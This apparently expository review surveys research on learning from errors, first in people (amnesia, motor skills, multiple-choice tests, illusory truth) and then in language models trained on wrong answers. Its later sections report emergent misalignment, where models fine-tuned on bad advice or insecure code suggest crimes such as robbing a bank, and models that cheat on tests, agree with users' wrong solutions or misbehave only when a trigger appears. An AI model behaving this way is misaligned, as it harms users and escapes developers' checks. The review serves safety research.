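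In the errorless version, the therapist demonstrated each step, talked the person through it and intervened as soon as a mistake seemed likely. In the trial-and-error version, the person tried alone for the first ten minutes. After that, the therapist could ask questions and, if necessary, explain the correct step. Assessors who did not know which training a person had received then rated videos of the tasks.

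Both groups improved and kept their gains for six months, but neither did significantly better than the other. The researchers had planned the trial to be large enough to detect a small difference, so the result counts against any large advantage for errorless learning in this setting. By contrast, Voigt-Radloff and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis of 192 people with amnesia found a large benefit.

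The difference may come from how severe the memory problems were, since people with mild to moderate dementia may remember enough about a mistake to avoid repeating it. The tasks could also matter, because someone who has forgotten laying a table can still see that the forks are missing, whereas a wrong guess at a word leaves no visible trace. The trial-and-error group also eventually received correct instructions. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* mentions reports that trial and error has longer-lasting effects than errorless learning, both in early dementia and in people in their twenties.

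The evidence is limited even for some conditions in which severe amnesia is common. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome*, a review of research on a memory disorder often linked to alcohol, found only four studies of errorless learning, and their quality was mixed.

### Learning to throw, putt and walk

Teachers of movement skills use errorless learning for a different reason. They make early practice so easy that learners rarely fail, for instance by starting golfers close to the hole and gradually moving them back. The theory is that people who often miss start to adjust their movements consciously, which uses up attention and makes the movements less automatic. This can happen even when learners remember their errors.

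*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 experiments with 1,509 participants and pooled those with comparable measures. In the table, positive numbers favour errorless learning, and the ranges are 95% intervals. "Success" means completing the task, such as getting the ball in the hole, and "accuracy" means how close the movement comes to its target.

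| Learners | Effect on success (*g*) | Experiments | Effect on accuracy (*g*) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 (−0.31 to 1.32) | 14 | 0.85 (0.12 to 1.59) | 8 |
| Children | 1.01 (−0.07 to 2.10) | 6 | 0.66 (0.18 to 1.13) | 4 |
| Young adults | −0.06 (−1.38 to 1.25) | 7 | 1.21 (−1.09 to 3.51) | 3 |
| With impairments | 0.80 (0.44 to 1.17) | 4 | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.47) | 3 |
| Without impairments | 0.39 (−0.78 to 1.56) | 10 | 0.86 (−0.39 to 2.11) | 5 |

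Only one experiment on each measure involved older adults, so the researchers could not calculate an average for them.

Wong and colleagues conclude that errorless learning may particularly help children and people with impairments, but their estimates only weakly support this. For accuracy, the estimated effects for people with and without impairments are almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.86. Only the first is statistically significant, because results varied less in that group. The estimated effect is larger for young adults than for children, but so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

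The estimate of the overall effect on accuracy is probably too high as well. It fell from 0.85 to 0.36 when the researchers left out two experiments with a high risk of bias, though it remained significant. Only one of the 31 experiments had a low risk of bias, and the researchers rate the certainty of all their evidence as low or very low.

Even a real benefit would be little evidence about lost records. The impairments in the pooled experiments were mostly intellectual disability and autism, and in one case the loss of part of a leg. People who throw a ball at a target can also usually see that they have missed. The review left out tests on new tasks, where Keith and Frese found the largest advantage for people who had made errors. Practice without errors could therefore improve the practised movement but prepare people less well for a different one.

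### Remembering the wrong option

Healthy people can also learn errors, including from ordinary tests. A student who does not know the capital of Australia may choose Sydney on a multiple-choice test because it is the largest city. If nobody corrects her, she may later give Sydney as the answer when no options are listed. Psychologists call this the negative suggestion effect.

Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students a multiple-choice test, then a test on which they had to produce the answers themselves and were warned not to guess. Taking the first test greatly improved students' later scores, but when they had read more wrong options, they improved less and gave more of those options as answers. Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, found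 that this harm shrank after a week but did not disappear.

Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, attribute the persistence of wrong options to faulty reasoning rather than to familiarity, which is why wrong options persist in people with amnesia. A student who picks Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the largest city doesn't know that it is wrong, and will probably reason the same way next time. Marsh and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of taking a test outweigh the harm from the false facts students learn from it.

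Errors do less harm when people receive feedback. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), students read passages and took a multiple-choice test on them. On a later test, those who had received immediate or delayed feedback gave more correct answers and fewer of the wrong options from the first test than those who had received none. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, marking an answer right or wrong does little by itself, and people need to see the correct answer. Feedback can be especially memorable when someone was confident in the error, which is called the hypercorrection effect.

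People do not always remember corrections, however. In one experiment in *Memory and truth*, people who answered a question wrongly and were then given the correct answer recalled it only 56% of the time on the final test. *Sorry, Am I Intruding?* reports three experiments in which people took true/false tests. When people had studied before the test, they later gave some of its false statements as answers, though at a fairly low rate. They did this even though the researchers had told them the statements were false and supplied the truth.

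The effect was also larger when people took the true/false test after studying the material rather than before, even though those who had already studied chose fewer wrong answers on the test. Perhaps people who take the test first correct the false statements as they study, while those who study first see the false statements last.

Wrong options can be useful. Little et al. found that multiple-choice tests helped people recall information about the incorrect options, while tests without options did not. A student may have to recall what she knows about Sydney, for instance, to rule it out. *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory* found that extra wrong options improved memory for lists of unrelated words but harmed memory for facts from a text. The researchers think the outcome depends on how well people do on the first test.

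### Do warnings stop false claims from seeming true?

A wrong answer can influence people even if they never chose it. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated it in 1977 by asking students to rate 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

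General warnings help only partly. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told people about the effect and asked them to avoid it. The warning made no significant difference in their first experiment. In the second, they added reminders and checked that people had understood, and the effect shrank but did not disappear.

Marking a specific claim as false works better at first, but people can forget that it was marked false. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, told younger and older adults once or several times that certain consumer claims were false. Repeated warnings helped older adults in the short term, but three days later made them more likely to remember the claims as true. They recognised the claims but had forgotten the context in which they heard them, much like the patients who accepted their own wrong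 guesses.

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, also found that the effect of a correction fades, especially among people over 65, but lasts longer when the explanation is more detailed. This may help explain why refutation texts still have an effect weeks later, since readers who forget that a claim was labelled false may still remember why it is false.

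Knowing the truth does not always protect people from repeated errors. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed people false statements, such as that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made such statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer, apparently because they did not always use that knowledge.

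### Learning less from one's own failures

Failure can also discourage people from paying attention. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) conducted five studies with 1,674 participants. People answered questions with two options and then heard whether they were right or wrong, so either message revealed the correct answer. Yet they learned less when they heard that they had failed, even when they could earn money for learning.

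People learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach therefore think that people stop paying attention after their own failures because failure threatens how they see themselves. Participants also remembered fewer of their own choices after failing. If they had stopped paying attention, they may never have stored a good record of the error, even though they knew about it at the time.

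The effect may depend heavily on the kind of feedback. Someone who hears "wrong" still has to work out the correct answer, which someone who hears "right" has already chosen. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Failure to learn from failure is mitigated by loss-framing and corrective feedback*. They found the effect again, but it was weaker when the feedback gave the correct answer or when they presented the stakes as a possible loss.

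These results are compatible with the benefits of error management training. Trainees could keep working after a mistake and had slogans to reassure them, while Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's participants were mostly just told whether they were right or wrong. The comparisons also differ. Someone may learn less from a question she gets wrong than from one she gets right, and still learn more from a hard course with many errors than from an easy one with few.

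### Does a missing record explain the harm?

The hypothesis that errors harm people who never learn, or later forget, that the errors were wrong fits amnesia well. It also fits uncorrected tests and the older adults who forgot warnings. But it needs to cover learners who never find out that an answer is wrong, learners who find out but later forget, and learners who know but don't use the knowledge. Feedback solves only the first problem.

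An experiment with healthy adults is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Prevention is better than cure*, 60 young and 68 older adults learned where everyday objects belonged in a chest of drawers on a computer screen. In the errorless version, the first drawer they tried was always correct. In the trial-and-error version, the program set in advance how many errors they would make, from zero to five, before finding the correct drawer.

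Both age groups remembered the locations better after errorless learning, but the number of errors made no difference. If each wrong drawer left a misleading memory, five errors should have done more harm than one or none. The harm may instead have come from the trial-and-error procedure as a whole, for example because searching distracted people from memorising the locations.

A clear record of errors can also fail to help. Große and Renkl's beginners did best when they were shown no errors, even highlighted ones.

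A more direct test would check whether a person still remembers, for each error she has seen, that it was wrong. If the hypothesis is right, the errors she repeats should mostly be ones she has forgotten were wrong. Comparing people with better and worse memories cannot establish this, because the two groups also differ in how well they remember the correct answers.

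## What does a language model learn from wrong answers it is trained to imitate?

A language model trained on wrong answers that are not labelled as wrong learns the patterns those answers share. If the reasoning in them is mostly sound, the model can improve. If the answers are all wrong in the same way, the model learns the error. Training on bad advice about cars or health can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

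### Training on failed solutions

Tian and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems and questions from the multi-subject exam MMLU. For each question, the model wrote a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before its final answer. The researchers called a trace correct if its final answer matched the reference answer and incorrect otherwise. They discarded the longest traces and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, about 3,600 in mathematics and 8,700 from MMLU.

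They then fine-tuned five other models on either the correct or the incorrect traces, without marking the incorrect ones as wrong. Four were Qwen2.5 models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the fifth was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.95% on mathematics tests before this training. Its average rose to 53.51% after training on correct mathematics traces and to 53.48% after training on incorrect ones. On general reasoning tests, which the mathematics traces did not cover, its average rose from 44.49% to 51.44% with correct traces, but to 66.19% with incorrect ones. The next table shows how each model did outside the subject of its training.

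| Model | General reasoning after correct maths traces | General reasoning after incorrect maths traces | Maths after correct MMLU traces | Maths after incorrect MMLU traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.50% | 52.39% | 35.36% | 38.35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.44% | 66.19% | 50.44% | 54.05% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.85% | 75.81% | 61.49% | 60.53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.31% | 81.17% | 65.76% | 65.71% |
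| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.72% | 51.07% | 9.68% | 13.96% |

After mathematics training, every model scored about 10 to 15 points higher with incorrect traces than with correct ones. In the other direction, when the models were trained on MMLU and tested in mathematics, incorrect traces raised the scores of the three smallest models by three to four points relative to correct ones, lowered the 14B model's score by one point, and made no difference for the 32B model.

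Much of this unevenness comes from a competition test that has only 40 problems but makes up a quarter of the mathematics average. The models attempted each problem once, so one more correct answer raises the test score by 2.5 points. Without that test, training on incorrect traces gives the higher average in all five models, but by only 0.6 to 1.5 points in the Qwen models.

A model that scores higher after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones can still score lower than it did before training. Llama's MMLU score fell from 66.49% to 62.14% after training on incorrect mathematics traces, and to 41.95% when it was trained on correct ones instead.

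### Why might failed solutions help?

Tian and colleagues think that failed solutions help because they are more varied than correct ones. They sorted the errors into nine types with 22 subtypes. Correct solutions tend to follow a few templates, and a model trained only on these may learn shortcuts that work only in mathematics.

The training loss fits this account. When the model trained on correct traces, the loss dropped abruptly each time it began another pass through the data. When it trained on incorrect traces, the loss fell more gradually and ended at a similar level. Tian and colleagues take the more gradual fall as a sign that the model relied less on shortcuts.

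The model trained on incorrect traces also spread its probability more widely over the possible next tokens than the model trained on correct ones. Entropy measures this spread. It is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. During mathematical reasoning, average entropy was 1.01 for the model trained on incorrect traces and 0.75 for the other. On other subjects, the averages were 0.92 and 0.67. The model trained on incorrect traces also wrote words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, which Tian and colleagues interpret as exploring more possibilities before settling on an answer.

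They used these findings to design gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), a method that trains on all the traces without sorting them. After the first pass through the data, each example gets the weight

$$w = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\bigr)$$

Here Δ is how much the loss on that example has fallen since the previous pass, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses α and β. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. Training therefore concentrates on the examples where the model is making the least progress. Early in training, most of the examples with the highest weights are incorrect traces, although the formula does not take into account whether a trace is correct.

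Qwen2.5-7B, trained on both correct and incorrect mathematics traces, averaged 55.18% in mathematics and 67.25% in general reasoning with the weighting, compared with 52.66% and 65.60% without it. Most of the improvement in general reasoning came from including the incorrect traces, rather than from the weighting.

### How wrong were the wrong traces?

Most of the "incorrect" mathematics traces may not contain a mistake. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose one error category for each trace, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 under "Evaluation System". This category is for traces marked wrong because the reference answer was incorrect or the checking program misread a correct answer, according to the instructions in their appendix.

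| | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Traces sorted as incorrect | 3,660 | 8,697 |
| Fault in the marking | 2,599 (71%) | 2,024 (23%) |
| Fault in the trace itself | 1,061 (29%) | 6,673 (77%) |

The counts are approximate, since Gemini may have misjudged some traces, and a trace with one label could have other faults. Even so, they give little support to the idea that the errors themselves were useful. The main result, a large and consistent gain, came from the set in which only 29% of the traces had a fault of their own. The MMLU set, where 77% did, produced much smaller gains in mathematics and lowered the four Qwen models' scores on general reasoning, the subject of the training, by two to five points compared with training on correct traces. The two sets also differ in subject, so comparing them is not a clean test of how much faulty reasoning a model can absorb.

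Even a trace with a real mistake can be mostly sound. In one example from the paper, the question is how fast Sam drove on average, given a graph of his distance over five hours. The trace misreads the graph's scale and puts the distance at 320 miles instead of 160. It then correctly divides by five and gives 64 miles per hour. A model that imitates this trace is still shown the correct way to calculate average speed, along with one misread graph.

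In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) checked a small sample of reasoning traces from two models by hand. Of 20 traces with wrong final answers, 13 had only minor problems. Of 20 with correct final answers, six had fundamentally flawed reasoning. In one of those six, the model counted the same combinations of school courses more than once and reached the right total by luck. Sorting traces by final answer is therefore a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad.

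### Could something else explain the gain?

The incorrect traces probably also came from harder problems, since models get those wrong more often. Tian and colleagues do not describe matching the two sets by problem. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found no significant overall difference between training on correct traces alone and training on a mix of correct and incorrect ones, but the incorrect traces helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

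*Hint Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on all 1,000 collected traces did much better than one trained on only the 421 with correct answers. Dropping the others removed many of the long traces on difficult problems, so the second model had fewer examples of how to work through such problems. It also had less than half as much data.

Training on more varied correct answers may work as well as including wrong ones. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), models averaged 43.7% on general reasoning tests after training on data that included wrong answers, and 43.4% after training on a larger number of distinct correct answers. This supports Tian and colleagues' view that variety matters, but suggests that developers can get it from correct answers alone.

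Slower fitting can also occur without errors. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared correct traces from two models on identical problems. Training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave a much lower training loss than training on the gpt-oss-120b traces, but worse results on new reasoning tests. The paper attributes the worse results to the reasoning patterns in the DeepSeek-R1 traces, which often explore redundant ideas. So more exploration does not always help, although the entropy results might suggest that it does.

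Part of the gap may also come from how the models format their answers. In the 14B and 32B models, about two thirds of the gap in general reasoning comes from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU-Pro. Llama scored 0.47% on that exam before fine-tuning, far below random guessing, so its answers must often have been in a form the scoring program could not recognise. A model trained on mathematics traces might likewise produce the right answer in the wrong form.

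### What if the reasoning itself is wrong?

To test this, Chandra and colleagues had a model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false theorems. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on mixtures of these and solutions that reached the correct answer, varying the share of flawed solutions. The table shows each version's best score on a test of competition mathematics.

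| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by people, all correct | 17% |
| Written by a model, correct final answers | 23% |
| Written by a model, wrong final answers | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

Training on ordinary failed solutions worked about as well as training on a mixture with 25% flawed ones, which fits the finding that most steps in ordinary failed solutions are sound. After training only on flawed solutions, the model solved fewer problems than the 12% it had solved before training.

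The same table seems to show that a model can learn more from wrong solutions written by a model than from correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues think this is because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own writing. When they had a model paraphrase the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Similarity to the model's own writing cannot explain the results of Tian and colleagues, because Qwen3-8B wrote both of their sets.

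Training on errors also does more harm in tasks where one mistake ruins the answer. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach an exact target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Reading comprehension is another exception to the benefit of training on failed solutions. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse after training on traces with incorrect answers than on traces with correct ones.

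Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, controlled the errors more precisely. They used a program to insert a mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into correct solutions to school word problems and carry the wrong number through to the end. They varied the type of mistake, its position and the share of altered solutions, then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each of 361 versions of the data.

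Accuracy, measured as the share of problems with at least one right answer in two attempts, fell steadily from 43.61% with no altered solutions to an average of 13.80% when every solution was altered. Mistakes in the first calculation did more harm than mistakes in the last, presumably because they made more of the later steps wrong. Sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer did the most harm, which makes sense because the test checked only final answers and these models had learned to write wrong ones.

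Misra and colleagues then reversed the damage by using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of how many solutions they had altered. They also tried fine-tuning the model on eight short examples with meaningless sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, before the reinforcement learning. Accuracy reached 69.30%, compared with 35.00% for reinforcement learning alone. These sums could hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so Misra and colleagues conclude that it learned the layout of a solution from the examples and how to solve problems from the rewards. They tested only one small model on fairly easy problems.

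In other experiments, the content of the reasoning hardly mattered as long as the final answers were right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained small models from scratch on word problems paired with reasoning traces from unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of new problems of the same kind, although they never wrote a valid trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) also trained models from scratch on traces unrelated to the problem, and these models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A model can evidently learn to produce right answers without using the written steps as a person would, so a false step in its training data need not mislead it as it might mislead a pupil.

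### Bad advice can change behaviour elsewhere

All these studies measured whether models gave correct answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended an earlier experiment on insecure code and found a different kind of harm. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer in one field.

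They tested each copy with 44 questions that mostly had nothing to do with its training, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers led to such behaviour in every field, but training on correct answers did not. Researchers call this spread from a narrow subject to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

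Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more harmful replies than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which were scored as incoherent rather than harmful.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used a tool that breaks its internal activity into features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better.

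They think that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making one of the bad characters more likely raises the probability of thousands of wrong answers at once, which reduces the loss efficiently. But that character also has opinions about money, power and people, which show up when someone asks about those subjects.

### How much bad advice does it take?

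Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect answers in a training set of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75%. The feature for bad characters became more active when only 5% were wrong, before any misbehaviour appeared in the tests. The researchers warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because others have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

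Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's data on cars, careers and education. All the models they used, which were openly available and came from three families, became misaligned. After training on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, the model they studied most closely, OLMo 3 7B, gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Training on only a random 5% of that data, or about 295 examples, had a slightly larger effect, but 1% was too little.

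The number of bad examples therefore seems to matter less than the data mixed in with them. In the OpenAI experiment, when a quarter of the health data was wrong, the model trained on 1,500 wrong answers and 4,500 correct ones. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, giving harmful answers 18% of the time.

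*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) tested this more directly with bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers had little measurable effect on misbehaviour, while replacing the same quarter with correct answers reduced it by about a third. Correct answers to similar questions appear to counteract the remaining bad ones.

The bad answers also differed in how much harm they did. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to the misbehaviour, then trained new models with some of them removed. Removing the 20% with the most estimated influence reduced the share of harmful answers from 45% to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%, apparently because influential examples made up more of the remaining data. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer cannot simply reuse a list made for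 another model.

### What decides between help and harm?

The clearest difference between the helpful and harmful data is how much of the text is correct. The failed solutions that improved reasoning contained many valid steps, and accuracy fell as researchers replaced those steps with false ones. But this difference does not explain why some wrong answers lower a model's accuracy while others change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

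How consistent the errors are may explain that. If every wrong answer about decimals in the training data treats the longer decimal as the larger, a model can fit all those answers with a single false rule, the same one many children use. If the wrong answers come from many unrelated slips, no single false rule fits them, and the correct method may remain the most common pattern in the data.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this idea with small models trained on equal amounts of true and false answers. When all the false answers followed one rule, the models preferred the true answer to the false one in only 47% of comparisons, no better than chance. Larger models did no better. When the false answers followed many different rules, the figure rose by 43 percentage points. Each particular false answer had become less likely, but the true answers'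 share of the probability did not rise when the researchers counted all the false answers together.

Bad advice is consistent in a broader sense, because a single character who gives harmful advice could have written all of it, even though the answers about cars and those about health contain different false statements. Human mistakes have no such common source. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions that people had written. Fewer than 1% of its test answers were misaligned, excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent. Training on mathematics answers that GPT-4o had made wrong on purpose did cause misbehaviour.

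This comparison is only suggestive, because training on human writing made the models incoherent after five to ten steps. The versions that remained coherent may have learned too little from it to misbehave. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that human writing could cause emergent misalignment, especially if it is more clearly malicious.

Consistently bad content is not always enough to cause broad misbehaviour either. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), misbehaviour fell significantly when researchers rewrote bad advice as a coding task without changing its content. It also fell when they turned coding data into requests for advice. Consistent errors are a warning sign, but a developer cannot predict from the content alone how far their effects will spread.

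## Does labelling bad examples change what a language model learns from them?

Labelling bad examples can greatly change what a model learns from them. If a label comes before each bad answer in the training data, the model can learn to give such answers mainly when it sees the label. Developers then leave the label out when people use the model. The most successful labels ask for the bad behaviour rather than warn against it. However, a prompt that resembles the label can bring the behaviour back.

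### What a label does to the lesson

Supervised fine-tuning on a labelled bad answer makes that answer more probable when the label precedes it. The loss has no term for the same question without the label, so the model's behaviour in that case depends on how the training generalises.

A good label limits the spread by leaving the model less to learn. Suppose again that a model, asked for the larger of 0.7 and 0.25, gives "0.25" a probability of 20%. Training on that answer starts with a loss of 1.61. If adding "Answer like a child who thinks longer decimals are larger" to the prompt raises the probability to 90%, the loss starts at only 0.11. The push on that token is then about an eighth as strong, so the model can fit the example while barely changing.

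Labels work differently for people and language models. A child who sees a cross beside "0.25 is larger than 0.7" is meant to reject the sentence, and the lesson has worked if she stops believing it. Fine-tuning instead trains the model to write the sentence after the label, and it has worked if the model doesn't write the sentence when the label is absent. People can come to believe a false claim if they forget the warning attached to it, whereas developers deliberately leave out the label when they use the model.

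Researchers had tied a model's output to markers before. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) cite several such methods, including a 2019 language model by Nitish Keskar and colleagues whose output depended on codes in its input. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored training text automatically and put a marker in front of it based on the score. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) report in *Mark, Don't Erase* that this reduced undesirable output. The projects on Tian and colleagues' list that put prefixes on wrong answers use the same idea. All these methods require a person or program to sort the good examples from the bad first.

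### Insecure code for a class

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, an experiment that OpenAI's researchers later extended. The models also misbehaved outside programming, for instance by promoting anti-human views. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned.

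The teaching request probably changes what the answer implies about the assistant, though it does not mark the code as wrong. An assistant that slips security flaws into a customer's program looks malicious, while one that supplies flawed code for a class is doing what the teacher asked. Fine-tuning on the classroom examples is therefore less likely to teach the model to imitate a malicious character.

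Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with the teaching context still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. The context had largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but some remained. When the prompt included "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models trained with the context gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none with the same prompt, which does not ask for misbehaviour, so the fine-tuned models were not just following instructions.

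### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams turned this effect into a method called inoculation prompting. Developers train the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They can add the same instruction to every example, so they do not have to sort the data first.

Tan and colleagues first tested two harmless habits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, with every answer rewritten to show both habits. Without a label, the model learned both. When each training prompt began with the label "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the label was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

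They then tested the method on three kinds of data that make models misbehave more broadly: insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and data containing only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model eight open questions a hundred times and counted the misaligned answers. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, including writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general.

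Wichers and colleagues tested four other cases, each combining a useful skill with an unwanted habit.

| Training data | Unwanted habit | What the added instruction told the model | Result after removing the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that return the one answer a visible test expects | Cheating on tests | Write code that works only for that test | With two of four instructions, more correct programs than before training |
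| Restaurant reviews with high ratings whenever they mention ambiance | Rating by that mention alone | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Praise for users whose mathematics is correct | Agreeing with wrong solutions | Behave as if the solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with a small loss in mathematics |
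| Persuasive but insulting replies from Reddit | Insulting people | Write a very mean reply | Less harassment with four of five instructions |

The first result is surprising because every program in that training set was an example of cheating. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned how to follow instructions and write valid code. This version of Qwen 2 had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so it had a lot to gain from almost any examples. Mixtral, which had already been trained to do so, improved only slightly.

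The exact wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong solutions, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement, so the model still endorsed wrong solutions, only less warmly. A developer therefore has to know which behaviour is the problem and describe it accurately.

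### Why do stronger requests protect better?

Before training, Wichers and colleagues measured how much of the unwanted behaviour each instruction produced. Instructions that produced more of it generally gave better protection when used in training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for both agreement with wrong solutions and cheating by Mixtral.

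These correlations include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so they partly show that relevant instructions work better than irrelevant ones. They are less useful for choosing between two relevant instructions. Three instructions that made the model very agreeable protected it poorly. The test was also useless for Qwen 2, which did not cheat before training under any of the instructions, although some of them protected it well.

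Wichers and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose we score a behaviour from 0 to 100. *D* is its level in the training data, and *E* is the level that the instruction already produces before training. The change that remains once the instruction is gone is then

$$\text{change} = k\,(D - E)$$

where *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If *D* is 90, *k* is 1 and the instruction already produces a level of 70, training adds 20 points to the behaviour in normal use. If the instruction produces 90, training adds nothing. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was consistently close to 1, and a little lower for large effects.

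The formula also predicts that an instruction that happens to bring out a wanted trait will, as a side effect, stop the model from learning that trait. In one experiment, asking for brevity kept the model from learning to be brief, but it still learned to be playful. In another, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

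Tan and colleagues tested whether a label's effect depends on what the model already expects. They first taught a small model to speak German after "You are Alice" and Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When these answers followed an ordinary prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when they followed "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt had no such effect. A similar experiment with capital letters worked less well.

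Part of the effect may instead arise because a model can tie everything it learns to any fixed text in the training prompts, whether or not that text describes the behaviour. According to Lee and colleagues, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke (2026) found that irrelevant text reproduced a substantial share of the published benefits. But Tan and colleagues found that neither a meaningless string nor a similar prompt that didn't mention errors protected models trained on insecure code.

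If the instruction leaves the model little to learn about the bad behaviour, the model should keep the wanted skill after the instruction is removed. If the model has instead tied everything it learned to the instruction, it may lose the skill without the instruction, and any similar prompt may bring back the bad behaviour.

### When the behaviour comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained with inoculation prompting can pass standard tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt, such as the inoculation prompt itself, acts as a trigger. They saw the same problem after mixing harmless examples into the training data, and after further training on good answers. They warn that developers may not be able to list the triggers in advance.

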